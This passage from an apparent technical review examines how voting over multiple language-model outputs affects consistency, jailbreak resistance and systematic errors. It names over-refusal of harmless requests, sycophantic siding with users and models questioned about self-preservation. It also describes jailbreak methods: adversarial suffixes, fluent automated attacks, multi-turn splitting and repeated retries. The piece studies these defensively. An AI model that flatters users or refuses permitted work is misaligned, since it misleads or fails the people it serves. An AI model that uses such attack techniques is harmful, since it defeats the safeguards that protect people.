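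Smaller paraphrasing errors are harder to spot. One paraphrase in *Say It Another Way* (2025) changed "the family with young kids" to "the family alongside young kids", which made the children separate from the family. Human annotators marked it as faulty.

### A change of narrator

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that for 37.9% of their Reddit dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under surface edits but changed when the point of view changed. Whether that change is noise depends on what first-person narration adds to the story.

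Suppose a user writes, "I saw my neighbour waiting for the parking space and took it anyway." In the third person, this becomes "The main person saw a neighbour waiting for the parking space and took it anyway." The narrator has admitted the fact that matters most, so the two versions should get the same verdict. If they don't, the difference is noise, and averaging the two answers makes sense.

Now suppose the user writes, "I didn't invite my sister because she has always been jealous of me." The third-person version says, "The main person didn't invite their sister because she has always been jealous of them." The jealousy was one side's accusation in a quarrel, but now an apparently neutral narrator states it as fact. A careful judge should be more sympathetic to the main person in the second version, so the change of verdict reflects a change in the evidence. Averaging the two verdicts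 would shift the result in the user's favor because of a claim that nobody has checked. A better rewrite would keep the source of the claim: "The main person says that their sister has always been jealous."

### Votes across styles, readings and models

Users who write differently may get different answers to the same question, and a vote over stylistic variants of the question can reduce the difference. Zhong and colleagues tested this on census records, asking OpenThinker2-7B whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. LLaMA-2-13B rewrote each question in the supposed styles of white and Black men and women. Before voting, the largest divergence between two groups' predictions was 0.16, on a measure where 0 means identical distributions. After a majority vote over variants, the divergences were about 0.09 or less.

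Before the vote, predictions were right for 60% of the questions in the supposed style of Black women and 70% to 75% of the others. The paper gives no accuracy figures after the vote, so the groups may have become more alike without the predictions getting better. The fall in divergence from 0.28 to 0.22 highlighted in its abstract comes from a separate experiment on open-ended text, in which the program also removed demographic cues, so it doesn't measure the effect of voting alone.

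A program can also vary the interpretation of a question. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, had GPT-3.5 write three interpretations of each yes-or-no question. They compared a vote by one model over all three interpretations with a vote by three models over one interpretation. For OpenAI's models, the vote over interpretations was on average 1.35 points less accurate than the best single interpretation, and the vote over models was 3.73 points less accurate than the best single model.

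That advantage is modest, and individual results vary. On the BoolQ test set, GPT-4 answered 80.4% of questions correctly when asked directly, 77.9% with a vote over interpretations, and 77.3% in a vote with two other models. On a set of medical questions, the three-model vote scored 92.8%, compared with 81.8% for GPT-4 with a vote over interpretations.

Rosales and Miret report a much larger benefit for Llama models, but voting can't explain all of it. On one test set, Llama 2 was right on 9.1%, 6.6% and 8.1% of questions under the three interpretations, and the vote was right on 53.8%. A vote can be right only if at least one of the answers it counts is right, so voting alone could be right on at most 23.8% of questions, the sum of the three rates. Some of the improvement may come from the way the program extracted "yes" or "no" from the replies.

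They also judged a third of a sample of BoolQ questions to be ambiguous, and ambiguity matters more for values than for trivia. "Is it wrong to hide my father's car keys?" could be about a prank or about a man with dementia who still drives. Voting over interpretations produces an answer to whichever one the program generates most often. The program could instead ask the user which one they mean, which would take a single message.

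*Opinion Fuzzing*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, recommends studying the spread of answers as well as averaging them. A program would vary the model, the phrasing and a simulated persona, then compare the answers along each dimension. In a made-up example about US solar capacity, asking whether a target "is achievable" raises the estimated probability by about 12 points. An average over phrasings would hide that effect. The proposal estimates that 400 short calls would cost between $0.11 and $3.80, depending on the model.

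For value questions, this kind of breakdown would show a developer which perturbations push the answers in one direction before any averaging. Personas need particular care because a model told to answer as a sceptic or a leftist gives the answer it associates with that character. A vote over personas therefore reflects the developer's choice of characters more than the model's usual disposition.

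### Measuring agreement across paraphrases

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, propose a score for how well a model agrees with itself. A program writes *k* paraphrases of a prompt and takes the model's greedy answer to each. The score is the share of those answers that match the most common one:

PC@k = (number of paraphrases that get the most common answer) / k

The average over many prompts is called semantic stability. Greedy decoding leaves wording as the main source of variation.

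A model can score higher by repeating a wrong answer. When Flouro and Chadwick asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, for the largest planet, it named Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others, and scored 0.20. A compressed version of the model scored 0.60 because it answered six of ten paraphrases with "the largest planet is the sun".

Flouro and Chadwick work for the company that developed the compression method, and their tests of it are small. On 50 factual questions, compression lowered stability from 0.44 to 0.23. They say some of the original model's inconsistency in arithmetic came from writing its answers in different formats. A stability score depends on a rule for deciding when two replies are the same, and that rule is harder to write for a paragraph of advice than for a number.

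### Combining answers that are not labels

Suppose six replies to a request are three refusals, two full answers and one hedged, partial answer. The simplest method is to classify the replies and take a vote. Refusal wins with three votes, and the program sends the user one of the refusals. The vote ignores everything except the label, so a blunt refusal counts the same as one that directs the user to a helpline. The best reply may also fit none of the accepted labels. On a moral question, for example, that reply may be "it depends on whether she knows". Rosales and Miret's program could label a reply "depends", but their answer key allowed only "yes" and "no", so "depends" always counted as wrong.

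Ebrahimi and colleagues avoid labels by choosing the most central reply. Their program converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings. It averages the embeddings and returns the reply whose embedding is closest to the average by cosine similarity (1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction).

The most central reply may be an uncommon one. A two-dimensional example shows this, although real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. Suppose the refusals are at (1, 0), the full answers at (0, 1) and the hedged answer halfway between them at (0.71, 0.71). The average of the six is (0.62, 0.45). Its similarity is 0.81 to a refusal, 0.59 to a full answer and 0.99 to the hedged answer. The program therefore returns the hedged answer, which came from only one run in six. This answer could be a sensible compromise, but it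 could also contain half of a set of dangerous instructions.

Choosing the central reply also preserves any bias that the replies share. Ebrahimi and colleagues had a model fill in missing words in sentences about people with stereotypically male or female jobs. The central reply fitted the stereotype in 169 of 375 cases with five samples per sentence, and in 175 with 30. Giving less weight to replies whose embeddings were closer to one sex than the other reduced these counts to 106 and 117. This weighting deliberately changes the model's disposition, because the developer decides which leaning counts as bias.

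The method also relies on the embeddings to distinguish opposing answers. Schröder and colleagues note that language models have often treated "good" and "bad" as very similar. An embedding with the same weakness might place "you should tell her" close to "you shouldn't tell her", and the program could then return either one.

Another approach looks for the largest group of similar replies. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) treats the densest region of embeddings as the model's consistent answer. In the example, that region contains the three refusals, so this method gives the same result as the vote without a list of labels. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) describes a method with a similar aim. On short factual and mathematical questions, where an ordinary vote is possible, the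 method's accuracy was within about two points of the vote's.

A program could also return the average embedding itself, but the user would get a list of numbers instead of a reply. If a model writes a new text to match that embedding, the text comes from one more run, so it can vary from run to run. Embeddings are more useful for measurement. Zhong and colleagues sorted replies into four clusters by their embeddings, then compared how often each group of users received replies from each cluster.

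### Voting on actions before carrying them out

For a task such as paying a bill, an AI agent usually can't do five runs and then vote on the results, because the effects of each run persist. Mehta (2026) points out in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* that runs also stop being independent if an earlier one changes a database that later ones use.

A vote over finished runs may add little, even when the runs do no harm. Mehta had agents answer 200 questions by searching for and reading documents, without changing them. A majority vote over three finished runs improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions, which commit an agent to a mistaken course and are often repeated across runs. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but those models then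 answered only 54% to 62% of the questions.

The alternative is to vote at each step, before acting. *AppCopilot* (2025), a system that operates a phone, shows several agents the same screen and asks each to propose an action. The agents first vote on the type of action, such as tapping or typing. The system then combines the details, using the most common proposal for typed text and a geometric centre for screen positions, and carries out a single action.

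Averaging screen positions can go wrong in the same way as averaging embeddings. If two agents want to tap "Cancel" on the left of the screen and two want to tap "Delete" on the right, the average position is in the middle, where there may be no button or a different button that no agent chose. The program should first group the proposals by button, then take a vote between the buttons.

The result also depends on how the votes are weighted. In *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing* (2025), agents propose actions independently, read each other's proposals, and then vote with weights equal to their stated confidence. One agent with confidence 0.9 can outvote two with 0.4 each. Reading the other proposals may correct an oversight, but it also makes the final votes less independent, so the first-round proposals are a better measure of how often the model itself would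 choose an action. If those proposals are split over an irreversible action, such as deleting a file, the program can still ask the user before it acts.

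## Does aggregation make refusals more reliable under attack?

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks do this by adding a string of apparently meaningless characters, chosen by an automated search, to the end of the request. If small changes to the string bring the refusal back, the model will refuse most close variants of the attacked prompt, so a vote over those variants should restore its usual refusal.

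Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that these strings are fragile in this way. They tested strings produced by GCG, a widely used search method, on two open models. For some kinds of random change, altering 10% of a string's characters cut the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully) to below 1%. They based a defence on this finding:

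1. The program makes N copies of the prompt and changes a random q% of the characters in each. It alters the whole prompt, since it can't tell where an attack string is or whether there is one.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A judge, which can be a keyword search or a second model, labels each response harmful or not.
4. If more than half of the responses are harmful, the program returns one of those at random. Otherwise it returns one of the others.

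Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2, both models from 2023. SmoothLLM brought both rates below 1% when it used more than six copies of each prompt and replaced characters at random.

Even two copies, one more model call than usual, reduced the rates to 13.9% and 3.1%. Part of that gain comes from how the program treats ties, since with two copies a single refusal is enough to block the request. Like the lower refusal thresholds considered earlier, this rule blocks more harmless requests. If each altered copy of a harmless request has a 40% chance of being refused, the request has a 64% chance of being blocked.

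### Guarantees for images and for text

The method comes from image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture and return the most common label. Suppose there are two labels, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the leading label wins on a share p of noisy copies. Then no change to the picture smaller than

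R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. An attacker could then change 1,000 pixel values by up to 2% of their range without changing the label.

The guarantee holds because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so the noisy copies of the original and of the altered picture overlap heavily. Like the bagging guarantee, it assumes nothing about the underlying model. It needs only p, which a program can estimate for each picture by sampling. However, the noise lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label against changes of size 0.5 for 49% of pictures, using a classifier that was right on 67% of unattacked ones.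 To guarantee anything against changes of size 3, they needed more noise, which lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures to 44%.

SmoothLLM's guarantee does need an assumption, and it concerns the attack. Robey and colleagues call an attack string k-unstable if it fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. Let α be the probability that a random copy changes at least k of them. The chance that the system blocks the attack is then

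Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over all t from N/2 upwards

This is the majority formula from earlier, with ties counted as refusals. An operator can't tell from a new prompt whether an attack in it is k-unstable, so they can't check whether the guarantee holds for that prompt.

Without such an assumption, a guarantee for text requires hiding most of the message in each copy. Suppose an attacker changes r words and each copy keeps each word independently with probability p. A copy contains none of the changed words with probability (1 − p)^r. Even if the model refused every copy of the original, the vote is guaranteed to remain a refusal only if this probability exceeds one half. For r = 8, p must be below 8.3%.

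Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, measured how hiding text affects accuracy, using a version of Llama 3 8B that they had trained on incomplete prompts. Its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 68.3% when it saw 90% of the tokens to 34.2% when it saw 10%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They also report guarantees against eight changed tokens with 70% of the text visible. However, their proof derives a stronger condition than the one stated in their theorem. Under that stronger condition, showing 70% of the text can't guarantee anything against even one changed token.

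### A guarantee that allows for exceptions

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working after a fixed number of changes. On 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, success rates instead fell gradually and levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with random character replacement, the rate after k changes was roughly

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

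They therefore call a string (k, ε)-unstable if it succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of its characters have changed. Setting ε to zero gives the assumption Robey and colleagues used for their guarantee. The new guarantee covers an attacker who can query the system but can't see the random changes or adjust the string in response to the individual copies.

In the paper's example, an organisation accepts ε = 0.05, and the fitted curve falls below that level at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and each copy changes 24. On average, 10 of those changes fall in the attack string, and at least 6 do in about 97.8% of copies. Each copy therefore blocks the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.929.

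Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest using ten copies to reach an overall defence success rate of 95%. But their formula gives 99.5% with two copies, and with ten the attack would get through about once in 50,000 attempts.

Those figures are probably too optimistic, because the fitted curve averages over many attack strings. If the 5% comes from one string in twenty that gets through on every copy, voting won't stop it. To check, a tester would have to record how often each string gets through. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also warn that the curve needs refitting for each combination of model and attack.

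### Repairing the text before answering

Random character changes can also make an ordinary request hard to follow. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced them with transformations that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) combine the two in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. Their program changes characters or words in each copy of the request, then repairs it with one of seven operations, including spelling correction, translation, summary and paraphrase. The model answers the repaired copies, and the program takes a vote. If the vote favours refusing, the user gets one of the refusals. If it favours answering, the model answers the original request.

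The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo are automated attacks that produce fluent text instead of meaningless strings. Erase-and-check deletes parts of a prompt and rejects the prompt if a filter flags any of the resulting versions. In the versions of semantic smoothing and Disrupt-and-Rectify shown here, a small trained network chooses the operation for each prompt.

| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Harmless instructions followed |
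|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 56.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 10.3% | 6% | 34% | 34.4% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

Disrupt-and-Rectify lowered instruction-following by 3.6 points, while SmoothLLM lowered it by about half. On GPT-3.5, Disrupt-and-Rectify cut PAIR's success rate from 56% to 12% and AutoDAN-Turbo's from 64% to 31%, with a loss of 2 points. Its repair step helps against GCG, which succeeded on 1.0% of requests to Qwen2.5 with the step and 10.3% without it.

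It is less clear how much the repair step helps with harmless requests. In one example, Vicuna ignored an instruction to write a letter in lower case when the prompt was damaged, but followed it once the prompt was repaired. But Disrupt-and-Rectify also answers the original prompt after a favourable vote, whereas SmoothLLM returns an answer to a garbled copy. Robey and colleagues found that a variant of SmoothLLM that answers the original prompt followed instructions as well as the undefended model. (As printed, their rule answers the original when the model refused the copies, which would undo the defence, so they probably meant the reverse.) A fair comparison would let both methods answer the original prompt.

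The "guaranteed" in the title refers to a theorem about voting. To block an attack with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that each copy leads to a refusal with probability

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N )

With ten copies and a target of 95%, the theorem requires α to be at least 0.887. Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, but the exact binomial calculation shows that about 0.70 is enough. The theorem takes α as given, so it can't be used to predict α for a new attack. AutoDAN-Turbo's 38% success rate in the table is compatible with the theorem, because many of its prompts presumably leave α below the threshold.

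### Attacks that survive rewording

If a jailbreak works through its meaning, for example by presenting a harmful request as part of a story, changing a few characters leaves it intact. The model then tends to answer the altered versions as well as the original. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested this in *Breaking the Assumptions* with 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion weights.

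With no defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts. The average attack success rate across all six was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with semantic smoothing. SmoothLLM lowered the rate for Granite 4.1 from 56% to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For Phi-4, it raised the rate from 24% to 38%.

Pratap and colleagues suggest that random characters disturb the surface features that Phi-4 uses to recognise a harmful request. Voting could also contribute, because it makes compliance almost certain on any prompt where the model answers most copies. A vote over unaltered copies would separate these explanations, but the study didn't include one. The increase is only moderate evidence that SmoothLLM makes a model less safe, because its p-value is about 0.03 and it is the largest of 30 comparisons, with no correction for multiple comparisons.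 The finding that SmoothLLM has no average benefit is more secure.

Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success on Vicuna and GPT-4, although PAIR's prompts are fluent too. Selection is one likely reason for the apparent conflict with this result. PAIR rewrites a prompt until the target model gives a harmful answer, so some of its successes depend on a lucky wording or a lucky run, and almost any change will make some of those attacks fail. Nobody had tuned the public prompts to the six models in this way.

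Smoothing a single message also can't reveal a purpose that emerges over several messages. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single prompts but gave harmful answers in 75.7% of conversations that spread a request over four turns, even with a separate monitor checking the conversation.

### Retrying and adapting

An attacker can also resend the same prompt until the model complies. If the model refuses with probability p on each run, the chance of at least one harmful answer in t attempts is 1 − p^t. For p = 0.8 and ten attempts, that is 89%.

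A vote makes each attempt much less likely to succeed, because one bad run is no longer enough. With 11 runs per attempt, the attack succeeds only if at least six of them comply. This happens 1.2% of the time, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 11%. On average the attacker needs 86 attempts instead of 5.

When p is below one half, voting makes a refusal less likely, so the attacker needs fewer attempts than before. Voting therefore gives attackers less reason to repeat one prompt and more reason to search for one that the model answers more than half the time.

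The evidence on attackers who search in this way is limited. Robey and colleagues optimised GCG strings against a mathematical stand-in for SmoothLLM, because the search method can't work directly on random character changes. The resulting strings were no more effective than ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues ran PAIR directly against each defended model. Its success rose from 52% to 60% against SmoothLLM on Vicuna, and from 20% to 22% against Disrupt-and-Rectify. These increases are small, but a failed attack shows only that one search method didn't get past the defence. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many image defences that had passed such tests.

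### Harmless requests and running costs

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because of a superficial cue such as the word "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) points out that both the model itself and safety mechanisms added after training can over-refuse.

Ordinary tests of helpfulness can miss refusals of harmless requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) evaluated two defences that refused fewer than 1% of standard reasoning, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts written to resemble dangerous ones, the same defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points compared with the undefended model. Neither defence works by voting, but the evidence for smoothing lacks a similar test. Lin and colleagues measured helpfulness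 only on instruction-following, and Pratap and colleagues did not include over-refusal in their comparison of the voting defences. The 3.6-point loss for Disrupt-and-Rectify may therefore understate the effect on people whose harmless questions sound dangerous, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist asking about poisons.

Smoothing also multiplies the number of model calls. In Lin and colleagues' tests, an undefended answer took 0.7 seconds, Disrupt-and-Rectify with ten copies took 7.7 seconds, and the two-copy version took 1.6 seconds. Against GCG on Llama 2, two copies did nearly as well as ten, with attack success rates of at most 1.0% and 0.8% respectively. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM performed better when a second language model judged the responses than when a program checked them for set phrases,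 but the operator then has to run that model too.

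## When does aggregation entrench a systematic value error?

A majority vote strengthens whichever answer a model usually gives, so it also entrenches a mistaken judgment that the model makes on most runs. The risk depends on how much of the model's error is inconsistency and how much is systematic bias.

### How much of the error can averaging remove?

Hägele and colleagues measure this with error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 when a model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 when all of its error comes from inconsistency. For the five wordings of the request about a partner's messages, it is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8, so averaging many runs can remove 80% of the squared error. For the fifth wording alone, it is 0.16/0.80 = 0.2, so averaging can remove 20%.

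When there are only two possible answers, a model's error-incoherence equals p, the probability that it answers correctly, because its variance is p(1 − p) and its total error is 1 − p. A vote over many runs gets a question right only if the error-incoherence for that question is above one half. Published figures pool many questions, so a high figure can still include some questions that the model nearly always gets wrong.

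To test averaging directly, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. Each answer gave a probability for every option. They averaged these probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers and compared ten separate groups of each size. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, while the bias stayed the same. This matches the theory, but the questions were about science and had agreed answers.

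Their results on safety are less direct. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini questions about topics like self-preservation and accepting changes to their objectives, and sampled each question 30 times. On the multiple-choice version, where the test designers had marked one answer as safe, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning. When the researchers removed the answer options, the embeddings of the free-text answers also became more spread out as reasoning length increased. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected. They could not measure bias in the free-text version because it had no marked answer.

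These results suggest that averaging can remove a larger share of the error on questions that take long reasoning. More error may still remain on those questions, because models also make more errors on them. Suppose the error is 0.10 on short-reasoning questions, 40% of it variance, and 0.50 on long-reasoning questions, 60% of it variance. Averaging out the variance leaves an error of 0.06 on the short-reasoning questions and 0.20 on the long-reasoning ones.

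Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what its designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it could dominate as models become more capable. This second part matters more for values than for science questions. If human raters reward flattery, a model can learn its training objective perfectly and flatter users on every run.

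### Stable errors in a medical test

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement, and the researchers counted a high-risk error each time a model chose one.

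For eight of the models, they compared one greedy answer with a majority vote over 20 samples, except for two DeepSeek models, where the vote used five and three samples. The table shows the averages.

| Information given with the question | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, vote | High-risk errors, one answer | High-risk errors, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 80.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Retrieved articles | 80.8% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
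| Clinician's explanation plus a distracting sentence | 94.5% | 94.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Voting changed every average by less than one percentage point, partly because the models' answers rarely varied between samples. Their average agreement without extra information was 96.7, where 100 means that all samples chose the same option. Another reason is that a greedy answer is often already the most common one, so comparing voting with greedy answers probably understates its gain over a single random sample.

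Giving the models a clinician's explanation had a much larger effect than resampling, cutting high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6% across all 34 models. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, so this is a best case that no hospital could reproduce. But it shows that the models could avoid most of these errors with better information, even though resampling hardly reduced them.

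Wind and colleagues also tested four ensembles, each a vote among three different models. On average, all three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions without extra information and 6.5% with retrieved articles. The worst case was an ensemble of Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1. With retrieved articles, it got 13% of questions wrong, and on 9% of questions all three members chose the same wrong option. If humans had reviewed only the questions on which the models disagreed, they would have missed more than two thirds of the ensemble's errors.

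The high-risk errors were concentrated in a few questions. Without extra information, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions, and on one question 33 of them did. Adding models to the vote would not help on such questions.

### Different models with the same mistakes

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a larger panel. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

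Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help because the models fail together is too strong. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and the vote scored almost ten points higher, beating 11 of them. It did not match the best model, but a developer can identify that model only with a set of labelled questions. The 87% may also be inflated by questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic.

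They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answer. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The figure is therefore no evidence that the group has knowledge a better voting rule could recover.

Some of the shared "mistakes" came from problems with the questions. Among the ten hardest, two relied on a document that the models had not received, one concerned a disputed doctrine about when the criminal law begins to protect life, and one had an answer option reading "thirty percent (10%)". When many models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong. This is more likely with value questions, where the people writing the key may hold a different view.

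Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, explain when shared mistakes defeat a vote. Let p be the average chance of a right answer, and let κ be the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. They define the truth margin as

Δ = p − κ(1 − p)

Δ is the right answer's expected share of the votes minus the share of its strongest rival. If the model is right 40% of the time (p = 0.40) and half of its wrong answers agree (κ = 0.50), Δ is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, and a large vote returns the right answer. If 90% of its wrong answers agree (κ = 0.90), Δ is 0.40 − 0.54 = −0.14, and a large vote returns the wrong one. Taking more samples from the same model changes neither p nor κ, so it can't change the sign of Δ.

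They measured κ on questions where a vote over 20 samples had failed. Wrong answers were more concentrated than random choice would produce, and on many questions they were all the same. Looking only at failed votes exaggerates this, since a wrong option usually needs many votes to win. The stronger evidence is that the concentration was higher in larger models and in models trained for reasoning. Although a more capable model may get fewer questions wrong, voting may be less likely to correct its remaining errors.

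Asking the model to reconsider didn't reliably help either. Shen and Yao had Qwen3-8B answer questions without reasoning, then reason through the same questions from the start. On puzzles based on short stories, it repeated 62% of its initial errors. In a separate test, they asked the model to choose between an answer from midway through its reasoning and its final answer. It chose the final answer at least 95% of the time. On the story puzzles, it never chose the earlier answer when only that one was right.

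### Cues that survive paraphrasing

Sycophancy can cause a shared mistake in value judgments. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on personal dilemmas and on statements with unsupported assumptions, such as a claim that a partner's silence proves he takes the speaker for granted. Each item came in eight versions. One was neutral, one asked the model to judge independently, and others added a line expressing confidence, doubt, distress or a need for reassurance.

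Requests for reassurance made the models more likely to side with the user. On the unsupported statements, agreement rose by 22.4 percentage points compared with the neutral version. On Reddit posts where the forum had blamed the poster, the share of verdicts clearing the poster rose by 15.3 points. When the researchers repeated the test on some of the items with two other wordings of the request, the average increases were 19.8 and 14.2 points, almost as large as with the original wording.

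A program that paraphrases the user's message faithfully will therefore keep most of the effect. Huang and colleagues did not test voting, but we can estimate its effect with the majority formula. Suppose a model wrongly sides with a user in 40% of runs when the message is neutral and in 55% when the user pleads for reassurance. A majority vote over 21 runs changes those rates to 17% and 68%, and a vote over 101 runs changes them to 2% and 84%. The plea raises the error rate by 15 points for a single answer and by 82 points for the vote over 101 runs.

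Being swayed by the plea is also more clearly an error than being swayed by a report that other people blamed the narrator, because "I really need you to tell me that I am not" at fault is evidence only of what the user wants to hear. It remains somewhat uncertain which verdicts are wrong, since the forum's judgment doesn't settle what is moral and a model's disagreement with it may be justified.

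*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports a similar result for models that interpret images. Measured in log-odds, the differences between kinds of pressure, such as a flat assertion and an appeal to authority, were 2.1 times as large as those between paraphrases of the same kind. Averaging over paraphrases evens out the smaller differences but leaves the larger ones.

A stability score can fail to detect a systematic value error. Huang and colleagues compare every pair of versions of an item and measure how often the model sides with the user in one but not the other, so a lower score means a more stable model. A model that sides with the user in all eight versions scores 0, the same as a model that never does. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.12 out of a possible 0.57 on requests for advice, yet a judge model rated 67% of its answers to the neutral versions as sycophantic. Huang and colleagues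 warn that their stability score means little without the rate of sycophancy.

### Why agreement looks like conviction

When twenty runs give the same verdict, their agreement mainly shows that the model would give the same answer again. Agreement is often also evidence that the answer is right. The agents that Mehta tested, for example, were more accurate on questions where three runs agreed. But how likely an agreed answer is to be right depends on how often the model is consistently wrong.

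Suppose a model answers a large set of value questions. It gives the right answer to 90% of them in nine runs out of ten, and the wrong answer to the other 10% in nine runs out of ten. A single answer to a randomly chosen question is right 82% of the time. Someone who treats ten identical answers as independent evidence, each 82% reliable, would calculate about a one in four million chance that they are all wrong. The true chance is one in ten, and it would be the same for a hundred identical answers, because unanimity is equally common in both groups of questions.

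The radiology results show the same problem in real data. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how consistent a model's choices were over repeated samples. Without extra information, average confidence was 94.9 on correct answers and 87.8 on high-risk errors. In about two thirds of the high-risk errors, confidence was at least 80. With the clinicians' explanations, high-risk errors became much rarer, but confidence in the remaining ones was still high.

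Smaller models on harder questions give a more extreme result. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers to each of 198 GPQA questions from two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. On the questions where a model's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, although larger gains on other questions raised both models' average accuracy by a few points. Current frontier models answer such questions far better, so the rates are out of date, but voting can still lower accuracy wherever a model's most common answer is wrong.

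A confidence threshold can also favour biased answers. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested six models built to make quick decisions inside other software. Each returns a probability for every option, and the software acts on the most probable one, which is also the option a vote over unlimited runs would select. Some questions asked which of two people fitted a description, with no evidence either way. When IBM's granite-switch named someone, it named the person suggested by a gender stereotype 76% of the time. After Havinga discarded its low-confidence answers, the share rose to 85%, because the filter removed many stereotyped answers but a larger proportion of those naming the other person. Two other models showed a similar rise, and one showed a small fall.

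Taking the top answer also increased biases in moral judgment. The models rated on a seven-point scale how acceptable it would be to harass a man or a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. For Jev, a commercial model, the average rating was 1.69 points higher when the victim was a man. When Havinga used only the most probable rating from each response, the gap was 4.5 points. He counts any gap as a bias because he holds that a victim's gender should make no difference. He says this is a moral position that can't be settled with data.

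### Mixing models

A vote among different models may avoid entrenching one model's error, because the others may not share it. Shen and Yao tested this on questions where Qwen3-8B had changed its answer during its reasoning. They compared three new samples from Qwen3-8B with a mixed panel of one answer each from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the mixed panel was right 54% and 55% of the time, compared with 19% and 25% for the Qwen samples. On the story puzzles, the gap was smaller, at 56% to 51%.

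These results are good evidence that outside models can correct a model's stable errors, but weaker evidence that diversity itself helps. Llama-3.3-70B has almost nine times as many weights as Qwen3-8B, so the mixed panel may have done better partly because some of its members were better. A fairer test would compare the panel with three samples from its strongest member. The radiology comparison is closer to that test, and the ensembles there were on average slightly less accurate than their best member.

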